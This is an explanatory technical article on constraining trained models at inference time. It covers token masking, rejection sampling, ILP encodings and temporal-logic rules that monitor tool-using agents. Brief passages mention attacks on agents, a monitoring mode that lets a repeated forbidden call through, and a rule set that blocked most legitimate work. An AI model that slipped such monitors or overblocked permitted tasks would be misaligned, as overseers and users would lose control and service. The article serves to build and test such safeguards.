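# Enforcing hard constraints on trained models at inference time

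## What it means to constrain a trained model when it is used

Most trained machine-learning models can serve as scorers, functions that take an input and a possible output and return a number. A higher number means a better output according to the model. A word-labelling program scores possible labellings of a sentence, a translation system scores possible translations, and a robot controller scores possible movements. Without constraints, the system returns the output with the highest score or draws one at random according to the model's probabilities.

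Constraining a trained model at inference time, when people use it after training, means writing down rules that every output must obey and having a separate program enforce them. That program may be a solver that searches for the best permitted output, a decoder that steers the model as it writes, or a checker that inspects the finished result. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, do not change. Researchers in natural language processing were using this approach by 2004. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer customers a version of it that makes a language model reply in a format other software can read.

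### The problem in symbols

The input is *x*, and the output space *Y*(*x*) is the set of all possible outputs for that input, good or bad. Output spaces are usually far too large to list. If each word in a sentence can take one of 12 grammatical tags, a ten-word sentence has about 62 billion possible taggings. The scorer is *f*(*x*, *y*), where *y* is a member of *Y*(*x*).

A hard constraint is a yes-or-no rule that no output may break, whatever its score. The feasible set *F*(*x*) contains the outputs that satisfy every hard constraint for the input *x*. The task is then:

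maximise *f*(*x*, *y*) over all *y* in *F*(*x*)

The constrained argmax is the highest-scoring output in the feasible set, which contains the outputs that satisfy every rule. If the rules contradict each other, the feasible set is empty, so a system needs a way to handle that case.

A soft constraint works through the score. Breaking it costs a finite penalty, and the system maximises

*f*(*x*, *y*) − Σₖ ρₖ *d*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

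where *d*ₖ measures how badly the output breaks soft rule *k* and ρₖ sets the price. Suppose one output scores 10 and breaks a rule, while another scores 6 and breaks none. At a penalty of 3 the rule-breaker still wins, by 7 to 6. At a penalty of 5 it loses. Under a hard constraint it loses at any score, which amounts to an infinite penalty. This notation follows Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, whose title names the combination of a learned scorer with rules of this kind.

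In an example from Chang and colleagues, a simple sequence model trained on only 30 labelled references had to split bibliographic references into fields such as author, title and date. It put the first words of a thesis title into the author field and labelled the "C" of "C programming language" as an editor. After they added the rule that a field may end only at a punctuation mark, the same model, with the same weights, labelled the reference correctly. They also point out that correct labellings in real data sometimes break this rule, in which case making it a hard constraint forces a mistake.

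The punctuation rule is declarative because it states what must be true of the finished labelling without giving a method for finding one. Bockmayr and Hooker (2003), in *Constraint programming*, contrast this with a procedural formulation, which specifies how to search. A procedure can set a variable to 0 at one point and to 1 at another, but a declarative statement that requires both has no solution, because all its parts must hold at once. The advantage of a declarative formulation is that the person who knows the rules need not know how the solver works. Freuder (2007), in *Holy Grail Redux*, described the goal this way: "The user states a problem; the computer solves it." In practice, however, finding a formulation that a solver handles quickly can take a lot of experimentation.

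### Why leave the weights alone

A designer can attach constraints directly to a finished model instead of training it until it follows the rules. Chang and colleagues note that retraining a complex language system is often expensive. They add that learning a rule can also be wasteful. For example, a rule might say that two types of entity may never appear in the same document. A model that has to represent this rule through links between pairs of labels needs a number of links that grows with the square of the document's length. Training must then estimate the weights on those links from examples, even though the designer already knew that the forbidden combinations should get a weight of minus infinity.

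Training also tends to leave some failures. For a feature that returns replies in JSON, a text format for structured data, OpenAI first trained its newest model to follow schemas, which describe the fields a reply must contain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the trained model complied 93% of the time on the company's benchmark. Masking out invalid tokens during generation raised the figure to 100%. That model is now old, but a developer who knows exactly what form a reply must take still has little reason to accept even a small chance of getting it wrong.

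Other rules are certain at any given time but change too often for anyone to retrain the model each time. Each application has its own schema, and a developer may change it from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of a similar feature for the Claude models, the first request with a new schema takes longer because the system has to compile the schema into a grammar. The system then keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

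Customers can constrain a closed model without seeing its weights. They send a schema with the request, and the provider's decoder enforces it. If the decoder does not support a rule they want, they can still check whether the finished reply follows it, since this requires only the reply itself.

Training still helps, because a model that already tends to follow the rule needs less correction. OpenAI used both training and enforcement, and Anthropic adds a prompt describing the expected format to every constrained request.

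### One example, four methods

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoder picks one and appends it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Now take a toy model that writes exactly two tokens. (The letters below are tokens and have nothing to do with the *x* and *y* of the formulas.)

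| Text | Probability | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `xa` | 0.50 | forbidden |
| `xb` | 0.10 | allowed |
| `ya` | 0.35 | allowed |
| `yd` | 0.05 | forbidden |

The feasible set is {`xb`, `ya`}, which has a total probability of 0.45. The model's first token is `x` with probability 0.60 and `y` with probability 0.40.

With probability as the score, a solver for the constrained argmax compares 0.10 with 0.35 and returns `ya`, every time.

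Token masking sets the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero at each step of generation. At the first step nothing is masked, because `x` and `y` can each still lead to an allowed text. A greedy decoder, which always takes the most probable token left, therefore takes `x`. The mask then removes `a`, so the decoder has to finish with `b`. The result, `xb`, is less than a third as probable as the other permitted text.

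A decoder can also sample each token at random from the masked probabilities. It then writes `xb` 60% of the time and `ya` 40% of the time, because it chooses between `x` and `y` with those probabilities and must then follow `x` with `b` and `y` with `a`.

The natural standard for judging those figures is the exact conditional distribution, which is the model's distribution restricted to the feasible set and rescaled to sum to one. It gives `xb` 0.10/0.45, or 22%, and `ya` 0.35/0.45, or 78%. Masking nearly triples the share of `xb` because the mask depends only on whether an allowed ending exists, not on how little probability the model assigns to it.

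A filter checks only the finished text. The toy model produces a forbidden text 55% of the time, and in those cases a filter used once returns nothing. The system can instead try again after each rejection. Let *p* be the chance that this process ends with `xb`. The first attempt yields `xb` with probability 0.10 and is rejected with probability 0.55, after which the process starts over. So *p* = 0.10 + 0.55*p*, which gives *p* = 0.10/0.45, or about 22%, exactly the conditional share. This holds in general. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that sampling with rejection provably reproduces the exact conditional distribution. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, call it the simplest unbiased method, but impractical when permitted outputs are rare. In the toy model, it takes 1/0.45, or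 about 2.2, attempts on average.

| Method | `xb` | `ya` | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained argmax | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Greedy token masking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling with token masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Filter, one attempt | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Filter with retries | 22% | 78% | 0% |

All four methods (the filter appears twice) obey the rule, since they never output `xa` or `yd`. They still choose differently, and two of them always give opposite answers, but testing only for violations would not reveal these differences.

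The toy numbers are realistic. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-writing model that had to complete a call to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to compute the rank of a matrix. The model gave 57% probability to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer allowed, and 19% to its valid replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gave 0.20% to `matrix_power`, a function that does something else. With masking, the decoder could still begin with the token `matrix`, since some valid function names start that way. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.59% of its probability on `rank`, which the mask now removed. As a result, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%, while the valid replacement stayed at about 20%. Li and colleagues calculate that rescaling over whole names would have cut the chance of starting with `matrix` from 60% to 0.55%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay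 and Senturk, 2026) proves that masking and exact conditioning can differ, using a small constructed case in which one branch gets 40% under masking and about 6% under the exact distribution.

### Choosing the best output or sampling from the permitted ones

The table reflects two aims: finding the best permitted output, and drawing permitted outputs at random with the right probabilities. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) treat these as separate tasks for a fixed model, and either can be hard to do exactly on long texts.

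Rescaling divides the probability of every permitted output by the same number (0.45 in the toy case), so it leaves their order unchanged. If the score is the model's probability, the constrained argmax is therefore the most probable output under the exact conditional distribution. In the example, a correct maximiser always returns that output, `ya`, while a correct sampler returns `xb` about two times in nine.

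The right aim depends on the task. A program that splits a reference into fields has to return a single answer, so it should use the argmax, since sampling would occasionally produce a worse labelling. A composer who wants twenty different melodies that all end on a given note needs sampling, because the argmax would give the same melody every time. Sampling also suits measuring how a model behaves under a constraint, because the argmax shows only the most probable output. The choice also depends on the scorer. Finding the argmax requires only a ranking of outputs, while computing the exact conditional distribution requires probabilities, which not every scorer supplies.

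Token masking only approximates either standard. The greedy version can miss the best permitted output, and the sampling version can get the probabilities wrong. Masking may still be the sensible choice, since it doesn't require searching over whole texts or repeatedly generating outputs until one is permitted.

### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee of this kind covers only the rule as written. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that masking guarantees only what the decoder can emit, not that generation will finish or that the result will mean the right thing.

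The first gap comes up in ordinary use. Dang and colleagues describe a decoder that keeps writing opening braces in a JSON object. Each brace is valid when written because closing braces could still follow, but if the text reaches its length limit first, the result is invalid. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a reply cut off at the token limit may not match the schema, and lists two other exceptions. A safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, and when a field allows only certain fixed values, the reply may contain one of them with different capitalisation. A program that checks for an exact match would reject that value.

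The second gap, between satisfying a rule and being correct, is wider. OpenAI cautions that a reply in perfect JSON can still contain a wrong step in a calculation. The call to `matrix_power` is the same kind of error, because it meets the requirement that the function exist but is still wrong.

Enforcement also cannot repair an incomplete rule. Suppose the toy rule is meant to exclude every harmful text but lists only `xa` and `yd`, when `xb` is harmful too. The filter would pass `xb` whenever the model wrote it, and greedy masking would produce it every time. The solver would avoid `xb`, but only because the model gives `ya` a higher probability.

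## Writing a rule in a form that can be enforced

Enforcement covers only the rule as written, so the first step is to write it precisely. A solver needs the output expressed as true-or-false decisions and the rules expressed as equations and inequalities over those decisions. *The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook* (Srikumar and Roth, 2023) collects recipes for this translation.

### Decision variables and inequalities

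For the ten-word sentence with 12 possible grammatical tags per word, a natural choice is one variable for each combination of word and tag, 120 in all. The variable for "word 3 is a verb" equals 1 if that is true and 0 otherwise. The scorer assigns a number to each variable, and the score of a tagging is the sum of the numbers whose variables equal 1. Maximising such a sum over whole-number variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities, is an integer linear program (ILP), and ready-made solvers exist for it.

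The choice of variables limits what the scorer and the rules can refer to. If the scorer also gives a higher score to certain neighbouring tags, such as an adjective followed by a noun, the program needs a variable for every pair of tags at every position, which adds 9 × 12 × 12 = 1,296 variables. Extra rules must then tie each pair variable to the two tag variables it combines.

Because every variable is 0 or 1, adding variables up counts how many are true. Most of the recipes follow from this.

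| Rule | Linear form |
|---|---|
| At least one of *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 1 |
| Exactly one of them | *a* + *b* + *c* = 1 |
| At most two of them | *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 2 |
| Not *a* | write 1 − *a* in place of *a* |
| *a* is false or *b* is false | (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) ≥ 1, that is, *a* + *b* ≤ 1 |
| If *a*, then *b* | *b* − *a* ≥ 0 |
| If *a* and *b*, then *c* | *c* − *a* − *b* ≥ −1 |

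The rule "each word has exactly one tag" takes ten equations, which reduce the 2¹²⁰ ways of setting the variables to the 62 billion possible taggings. The rule "the sentence contains a verb" takes one inequality, which requires the ten verb variables to add up to at least 1.

A more complex rule is first converted to conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or" and becomes one inequality. Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" can be converted this way.

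One of Srikumar and Roth's worked examples concerns a program that reads a text and labels how each event in it affects each other event: it causes it, prevents it, or neither. The English rule is that if one event causes or prevents a second, the second neither causes nor prevents the first. For events 1 and 2, let *C*₁₂, *P*₁₂ and *N*₁₂ stand for "1 causes 2", "1 prevents 2" and "neither", and let *C*₂₁, *P*₂₁ and *N*₂₁ stand for the same labels in the other direction. The translation then runs as follows:

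1. Each direction has exactly one label, so *C*₁₂ + *P*₁₂ + *N*₁₂ = 1 and *C*₂₁ + *P*₂₁ + *N*₂₁ = 1.
2. The rule becomes "if *C*₁₂ or *P*₁₂, then *N*₂₁".
3. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", which gives "(not *C*₁₂ and not *P*₁₂) or *N*₂₁".
4. In conjunctive normal form this is "(not *C*₁₂ or *N*₂₁) and (not *P*₁₂ or *N*₂₁)".
5. The two clauses become *N*₂₁ − *C*₁₂ ≥ 0 and *N*₂₁ − *P*₁₂ ≥ 0.

Swapping the two events adds no new constraint. If event 2 causes event 1, then *N*₂₁ is 0, so *C*₁₂ and *P*₁₂ must also be 0, which leaves only *N*₁₂.

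The single inequality 2*N*₂₁ − *C*₁₂ − *P*₁₂ ≥ 0 can replace the two in step 5. If *C*₁₂ or *P*₁₂ is 1, it holds only when *N*₂₁ is also 1. For the rule that three decisions must be all true or all false, the mechanical route produces six inequalities, one for each ordered pair of decisions, but the two equations *y*₁ = *y*₂ and *y*₂ = *y*₃ permit exactly the same outputs. In Srikumar and Roth's timings, solvers ran faster on compact encodings.

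### Rules about sequence, nesting and order

Inequalities suit outputs with a fixed list of decisions, but other notations are more natural for texts or series of actions, which can have any length.

A regular expression describes a pattern of symbols. For example, `a*b*`, a standard expression that also appears in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025), permits any number of a's followed by any number of b's. An equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, reads the text one symbol at a time. For `a*b*` it needs three states: "no b yet", "b seen" and "broken". An a after a b moves the machine to "broken", and it stays there whatever symbols follow. A program can therefore check the next symbol using only the current state.

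Regular expressions work well for dates, codes and identifiers. The pattern `[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}` fixes the form of a date, although it also permits 2026-99-99 unless the writer restricts the month and day. Regular expressions cannot count without limit because they have only a fixed number of states. *Language Generation* (2025) notes that no regular expression describes the set of texts in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's.

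A context-free grammar can describe strings made of some number of `a`s followed by the same number of `b`s. It needs only two rewriting rules. *S* may become `a` *S* `b`, or *S* may become nothing. Starting from *S*, applying the first rule twice and the second once gives `aabb`. With opening and closing brackets in place of `a` and `b`, the same grammar describes nesting, which JSON and programming languages rely on. A pushdown automaton can check whether a string follows a context-free grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) defines this machine as a finite automaton with a stack. It can add a symbol to the stack at each opening bracket and remove one at each closing bracket. A context-free grammar cannot, however, require a program to declare every variable before using it.

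Temporal logic expresses rules about the order of events. Here it applies mainly to agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. An agent's trace is the ordered record of its calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example G(search → F cite), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". This rule requires a citation at some point after every search.

"Approval before a refund", a policy that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use as an example, has at least three formal readings:

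- **First approval before first refund.** Elkoussy and Perez's predicate Before(approve, refund) compares the first occurrence of each call, and it is false if either never occurs.
- **No refund until an approval.** The formula (not refund) W approve uses W, "weak until", which also accepts a trace with neither call.
- **A new approval for every refund.** A template in DECLARE, a rule language for business processes, covers this. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) gives its formula, which requires an approval since the previous refund.

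| Trace | First before first | No refund until approval | New approval each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, refund | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| look up order | breaks | obeys | obeys |
| approve, refund, refund | obeys | obeys | breaks |
| refund, approve | breaks | breaks | breaks |

Under the first reading, an agent that answers a simple question about an order breaks the refund policy. Under the first two readings, one approval covers any number of refunds.

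Checking the order of calls is often not enough either. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, formalise a shop's rule that the agent must first confirm a customer's identity. Their formula requires that, before the agent opens an order, an identity lookup has succeeded and the customer it found owns that order. Without the second condition, customers could identify themselves truthfully and then read someone else's order.

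Xiao and colleagues compile each temporal formula of this kind into a finite automaton, which then checks the trace call by call. Some formulas can't be used to stop a bad call. Elkoussy and Perez note that G(search → F cite) can't be shown to be violated while the agent is running, because a citation may still come, so they leave such rules for checking after the run. A version with a deadline, such as a citation within five calls of the first search, can fail during the run, so a checker can enforce it. Every temporal rule also depends on what the trace records, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes matters as much as what the rule language can express.

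### Rules mined from data

Some rules are tedious to write down, or nobody knows them explicitly. Meng and Chang (2021), in *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data*, infer them from solved examples, each consisting of a set of scores and the best permitted output under those scores. Suppose two decisions have scores 2 and 1, and the best permitted output is (1, 0), which scores 2. The rules must forbid (1, 1), because it would score 3. No permitted output can score higher than the best one, so each example yields an inequality that all permitted outputs satisfy. Meng and Chang also look for linear equations that hold in every example.

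In Sudoku, encoded with 729 variables for the possible digits in each cell, 9,000 solved puzzles were enough to recover equations equivalent to the game's rules. The resulting program solved all 1,000 test puzzles. In an image-labelling task with 96 labels arranged in a hierarchy, a neural network got the complete set of labels right for 62.6% of the test images. Applying the mined rules to its scores raised this to 79.8%.

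Mined rules can be too strict when examples are few. If a mining program is given two solved Sudoku grids and both happen to have no repeated digits along a diagonal, it may treat that as a rule. In *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025) mined rules from five examples per problem. The unrefined rules accepted 82% of a sample of valid Sudoku grids but only 33% of valid nurse rosters. The system then tested doubtful rules by asking an oracle, a stand-in for a person who knows the problem, whether particular outputs were valid. This raised both figures to 100% and took 808 questions for Sudoku and 275 for the rosters.

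Rules learned from examples can also be too loose. Simonis (2026), in *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data*, mined rules for 15 puzzle problems from valid and invalid examples, and the rules classified every test case correctly. One problem was to place chess-like pieces so that none attacks another, and its rules left out one way the pieces attack. No test case depended on that omission, but most of the new solutions generated from the rules were wrong.

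### Checking rules before use

Hand-written rules can also be too strict or too loose, and each fault needs its own test. To find rules that are too strict, Srikumar and Roth suggest fixing the variables to a known correct answer and running the solver. If the program is infeasible, at least one rule forbids that answer. The punctuation rule that Chang and colleagues used for bibliographic references would fail this test on some real references. Passing shows only that the rules permit the answers tried. It doesn't show that the rules are strict enough, since an empty set of rules would also pass.

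To find rules that are too loose, the designer can have the solver generate outputs and ask someone who knows the task to look for bad ones. The missing attack was found this way. *ToolGuardian* (2026) stresses that a deterministic rule set can still be incorrect, and recommends mutation tests among other checks. In a mutation test, the designer deletes or alters a rule and sees whether any test result changes. In Simonis's puzzle, deleting the attack rule from a complete rule set would have changed no test result, a sign that the test cases were too weak.

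Finding contradictions between rules takes a separate search. The designer drops the scores and asks the solver for any output that satisfies every rule. The search has to cover a range of inputs, since two rules may agree on one input and conflict on another. If no such output exists, the designer can remove the rules one at a time, putting a rule back only if the rest can be satisfied without it. The rules that remain form a minimal conflicting set.

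This test is weak for agents, because doing nothing satisfies "no refund until approval". A better test is whether some permitted trace completes the customer's task. *MANTRA* (2026) goes further by describing what each tool requires and changes. A solver then searches, up to a set length, for a trace that follows the rules but could not happen with those tools, or one that could happen but breaks a rule. It returns any such trace as evidence. Checks that need less computation catch simpler mistakes. Before use, *NOMOS* (2026) rejects rules that name arguments a tool does not have or set conditions that no value can meet.

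When a rule set is long, it can be easier to state what the rules should achieve than to inspect them one by one. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many exceptions, but one of its goals is that secret data never reaches the agent's context. A language model tries to prove that the rules guarantee this, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. If the model finds no proof, it can propose a counterexample.

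A rule set can be safe and still stop too much useful work. In *NOMOS*, an automatic repair that retargeted one rule reduced successful attacks on a set of Slack tasks from 15 in 105 to none. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Hard or soft

The correct-answer test also helps decide whether a rule should be hard. A hard rule makes sense if correct outputs never break it and a violation would be unacceptable, as with a refund that nobody approved. If some correct outputs break the rule, a soft version can avoid the mistakes a hard one would force, but only measuring both on the task will show which works better.

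In an ILP, a soft rule needs one extra variable, *z*, that equals 1 when the output breaks the rule, and the program subtracts the penalty times *z* from the score. For "the sentence contains a verb", the inequality becomes (sum of the verb variables) + *z* ≥ 1. A tagging without a verb forces *z* to 1, which lowers the score by the penalty. If there is a verb, the solver sets *z* to 0 because that scores higher.

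### When no output satisfies every rule

Rules that pass every check can still leave no permitted output for a particular input. If a summary of a medicine leaflet must quote five 12-word warnings and stay within 50 words, no summary can comply, because the warnings alone take 60 words.

When no ordinary output satisfies every rule, one option is for the system to abstain. The designer can add a fallback output that does satisfy every rule, such as a reply with the value "cannot answer". It should score lower than any other output, so that the solver returns it only as a last resort.

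Another option is to relax rules in an order declared in advance. For the leaflet, the designer might allow the length limit to be relaxed but not the warnings. The solver first minimises the number of more important relaxable rules it breaks, then holds that number fixed while it does the same for less important ones, and maximises the score last. Penalties can do this in one pass, but only if the penalty for breaking a more important rule is larger than any possible gain in score plus any penalties avoided on less important rules. Either way, the guarantee covers only the rules that can never be relaxed.

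The third response is to hand the case to a person. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, but the rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The agent refused and passed the case to a person.

Their system also limits how often the model may retry a forbidden call, because repeated sampling can miss a permitted output that does exist. A system should therefore report "no permitted output exists" separately from "the search ended without finding one", since the first means someone should look at the rules or the request, while the second may only require more time.

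Whether a rule is a hard constraint can depend on how the system responds to a violation. Elkoussy and Perez define four responses to a forbidden tool call: log it and continue, block it with a warning, block it and halt the run after repeated attempts, or halt at once. Under the second, the system treats an immediate, identical repeat of the call as a deliberate override and runs it, so only the last two responses enforce a hard constraint.

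## Solving for the best output that obeys the rules

Once the rules are written as inequalities, a program must find the highest-scoring output that satisfies them. The method for doing this with trained models grew out of work at the University of Illinois. Roth and Yih (2004), in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, used it to label names and relations in news text. The Cognitive Computation Group's *Brief Summary of work on Constrained Conditional Models (CCMs)* (2010) lists that paper as the Illinois group's first work on CCMs. In 2012 Chang and colleagues set out the general form of the framework and tested it on bibliographic references and advertisements.

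### The constrained conditional model

A constrained conditional model (CCM) gives each output the score

**w**·**Φ**(*x*, *y*) − Σₖ ρₖ *d*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

and returns the output with the highest score. **Φ**(*x*, *y*) is a list of numbers called features, each of which records something about the input and output together. One feature might equal 1 if the word "Copenhagen" has the label "institution", and 0 otherwise. Training assigns a weight to each feature. **w** is the list of weights, and **w**·**Φ** multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The second part subtracts the penalties, as in the earlier formula for soft constraints.

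Chang and colleagues measure *d*ₖ, the degree to which an output breaks rule *k*, by reading the labels from left to right and counting the positions where a label breaks the rule, given the labels before it. Chang, Rizzolo and Roth (2010), in *Integer Linear Programming in NLP*, illustrate this with the four tokens "Lars Ole Andersen ." and the rule that a field may end only at a punctuation mark. The labels author, author, editor, editor break the rule once, and the labels author, book title, editor, editor break it twice. If *d*ₖ recorded only whether the rule was broken, both labellings would get the same penalty, even though the first is closer to obeying the rule.

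The designer can choose the penalties or estimate them from labelled data. For the sequence model that Chang and colleagues used on references, the best penalty for rule *k* is ρₖ = log((1 − *q*)/*q*), where *q* is the share of word positions at which the correct labels break the rule. A rule broken at 1% of positions gets a penalty of log 99, or about 4.6. If no training example breaks the rule, *q* is 0 and the penalty is infinite, so a soft rule can become hard because the training set is small.

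A hard rule can have an infinite penalty, or the designer can leave it out of the sum and maximise only over the feasible set *F*(*x*):

maximise **w**·**Φ**(*x*, *y*) − Σ ρₖ *d*ₖ(*x*, *y*) over *y* in *F*(*x*), summing over the soft rules only

The two versions choose the same output whenever a permitted one exists. In their program, Roth and Yih replaced infinity with a very large number. The solver will then return a rule-breaking output if no permitted one exists, so a system built this way should check the output before using it.

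### Why rules stay apart from features

Mathematically, "breaks rule *k*" could be one more feature, with a weight of −ρₖ. Chang and colleagues concede that the distinction between rules and features is not obvious and that the choice is sometimes a matter of design. Besides avoiding retraining, they have several practical reasons for keeping the two separate.

One reason to keep rules out of the model's features is speed. If every feature depends on a single label or on two neighbouring labels, the Viterbi algorithm can find the best labelling of a sentence without listing every possible one. It moves from left to right and keeps, for each possible label of the current word, only the best labelling that ends in that label. For the ten-word sentence with 12 tags, this takes 1,296 comparisons instead of 62 billion. A rule such as "no label may appear twice" depends on the whole labelling,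 so the ordinary Viterbi algorithm could not handle it as a feature.

Another reason is that the designer knows a rule's penalty can only lower the score, whereas a feature's weight can be positive or negative. One of the search methods below depends on penalties never raising the score. Rules can also connect models that different people trained at different times, since applying the rules requires only the models' scores.

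Chang and colleagues also tested whether more training data could replace the rules. They trained their sequence model on 400 labelled references, including the 100 they tested it on. Even so, it labelled only 95.63% of the words correctly, because it represents only links between neighbouring labels. Adding the rules raised accuracy to 99.22%.

A specialist can instead build a particular rule into the model. Chang and colleagues compared this with attaching the rule from outside, using only the punctuation rule and 300 training references. Redesigning a model to score whole fields raised its result from 89.09% to 92.46%. Their simpler sequence model, which they did not redesign, went from 86.69% to 93.35% when they attached the same rule.

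### An example with two entities and one relation

Suppose a sentence mentions two entities. One classifier estimates the type of each entity, and another estimates the relation between them.

| Decision | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Entity 1 | location 0.55, person 0.45 |
| Entity 2 | person 0.80, location 0.20 |
| Relation | kill 0.60, none 0.30, live-in 0.10 |

"Kill" needs two persons. "Live-in" needs a person as entity 1 and a location as entity 2. "None" is compatible with anything. With the product of the three probabilities as the score, these are the four best of the 12 possible assignments:

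| Entity 1 | Entity 2 | Relation | Product | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| location | person | kill | 0.264 | no |
| person | person | kill | 0.216 | yes |
| location | person | none | 0.132 | yes |
| person | person | none | 0.108 | yes |

If each classifier picks its highest-scoring label independently, the result is a location that killed a person, which the rules forbid. The constrained argmax is (person, person, kill), because switching entity 1 from location (0.55) to person (0.45) lowers the score less than switching the relation from kill (0.60) to none (0.30). A system that fixed the entity types first and then chose a permitted relation would output (location, person, none), which scores 0.132.

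An ILP adds scores, so the products have to become sums. Taking logarithms does this without changing the order of the assignments. Let *L*₁ equal 1 if entity 1 is a location and *P*₁ equal 1 if it is a person, with *L*₂ and *P*₂ for entity 2, and let *K*, *N* and *V* stand for kill, none and live-in. The program is:

maximise −0.598*L*₁ − 0.799*P*₁ − 1.609*L*₂ − 0.223*P*₂ − 0.511*K* − 1.204*N* − 2.303*V*

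subject to

- *L*₁ + *P*₁ = 1, *L*₂ + *P*₂ = 1 and *K* + *N* + *V* = 1 (one label per decision)
- *P*₁ − *K* ≥ 0 and *P*₂ − *K* ≥ 0 ("kill" needs two persons)
- *P*₁ − *V* ≥ 0 and *L*₂ − *V* ≥ 0 ("live-in" needs a person and a location)
- every variable is 0 or 1

The best permitted assignment scores −1.532 and the forbidden one −1.332, so a soft version of the requirement on "kill" would change the answer with any penalty above 0.20.

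Roth and Yih's own program is longer because it has an extra variable for every combination of a relation label with the label of one of its entities. Forbidden combinations have an infinite penalty. A designer can instead give an unlikely combination a finite penalty, which makes the rule soft.

### How a solver reaches the best answer

A program can check 12 assignments one by one, but larger problems have too many to check this way. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs, so with four entity types and six relation labels there are about 10⁷⁶ assignments. Integer linear programs (ILPs) are hard to solve in the worst case, but solvers often find the optimum after examining very few possibilities.

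The first step is to relax the problem by letting each variable take any value between 0 and 1. This produces a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with millions of variables. The relaxed problem includes every solution to the original, plus fractional ones, so its best score is at least as high. If the best relaxed solution contains only whole numbers, it is also the best solution to the original problem. This happens in the example above, where the relaxation returns *P*₁ = *P*₂ = *K* = 1 immediately.

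Sometimes the relaxed solution contains fractions. Suppose a program has to pick non-overlapping names from a five-word passage. Candidate *a* covers words 1 to 3 and scores 5, candidate *b* covers words 2 to 4 and scores 4, and candidate *c* covers words 3 to 5 and scores 4. Every pair overlaps, so the rules are *a* + *b* ≤ 1, *b* + *c* ≤ 1 and *a* + *c* ≤ 1. The relaxation sets all three variables to ½, for a total of 6.5, but the program can't select half a name. Rounding up selects all three names and breaks every rule, while rounding down selects none and scores 0.

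Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem:

1. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value, here *a*, and creates one problem with *a* = 1 and another with *a* = 0.
2. With *a* = 1, the rules force *b* and *c* to 0. The total is 5, and the solver keeps this as the best permitted output so far.
3. With *a* = 0, the relaxation can reach at most 4. No output in this branch can beat 5, so the solver drops the whole branch.
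4. No branches remain, which proves that 5 is the best possible total.

On a larger problem, the solver splits branches repeatedly. The running time depends mostly on how early the bounds let it drop branches.

A cutting plane is an added inequality that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current fractional one breaks. All three candidate names contain word 3, so at most one can be right, and the solver can add *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 1. This rules out the three halves, which add up to 1.5. Solving the relaxation again gives *a* = 1 and a total of 5, with no branching. Solvers often combine cutting planes with branching. Chang, Rizzolo and Roth describe a related method for problems with too many rules to write out, in which the solver starts with some of the rules and adds others gradually.

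Roth and Yih needed neither technique, because the relaxation returned whole numbers in all of the thousands of cases they tried. A condition on the coefficients called unimodularity guarantees this result, but their program did not meet it, so the result is only an observation about one task. A longer 2007 version of their paper, *Global Inference for Entity and Relation Identification via a Linear Programming Formulation*, reports that all 1,437 sentences in their data took less than 30 seconds on an 800 MHz computer.

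A problem written as an ILP doesn't have to be solved with an ILP solver. Srikumar and Roth point out that choosing one label from a list is an ILP, but that comparing the scores makes more sense. *Learning to Speed Up Structured Output Prediction* (2018) draws the same distinction, but reports that Gurobi, a commercial ILP solver, was about as fast as other approaches even though it may not exploit the particular problem's structure.

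### Searching one decision at a time

A* search builds outputs one decision at a time and keeps a queue of partial outputs. For each partial output *p*, it calculates *g*(*p*), the score so far minus the penalties already incurred, and *h*(*p*), the most that the remaining decisions could add if there were no rules. Ignoring the rules makes *h* quick to calculate with the Viterbi algorithm or a similar method. The search always extends the partial output with the highest *g* + *h*, and it stops when the output at the front of the queue is complete.

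Chang and colleagues prove that this method finds the best output. For any complete output that begins with *p*, the remaining decisions add at most *h*(*p*) to the score, and the rules can't raise it, since penalties are never negative. The final score is therefore at most *g*(*p*) + *h*(*p*). An estimate that is never too low in this sense is called admissible.

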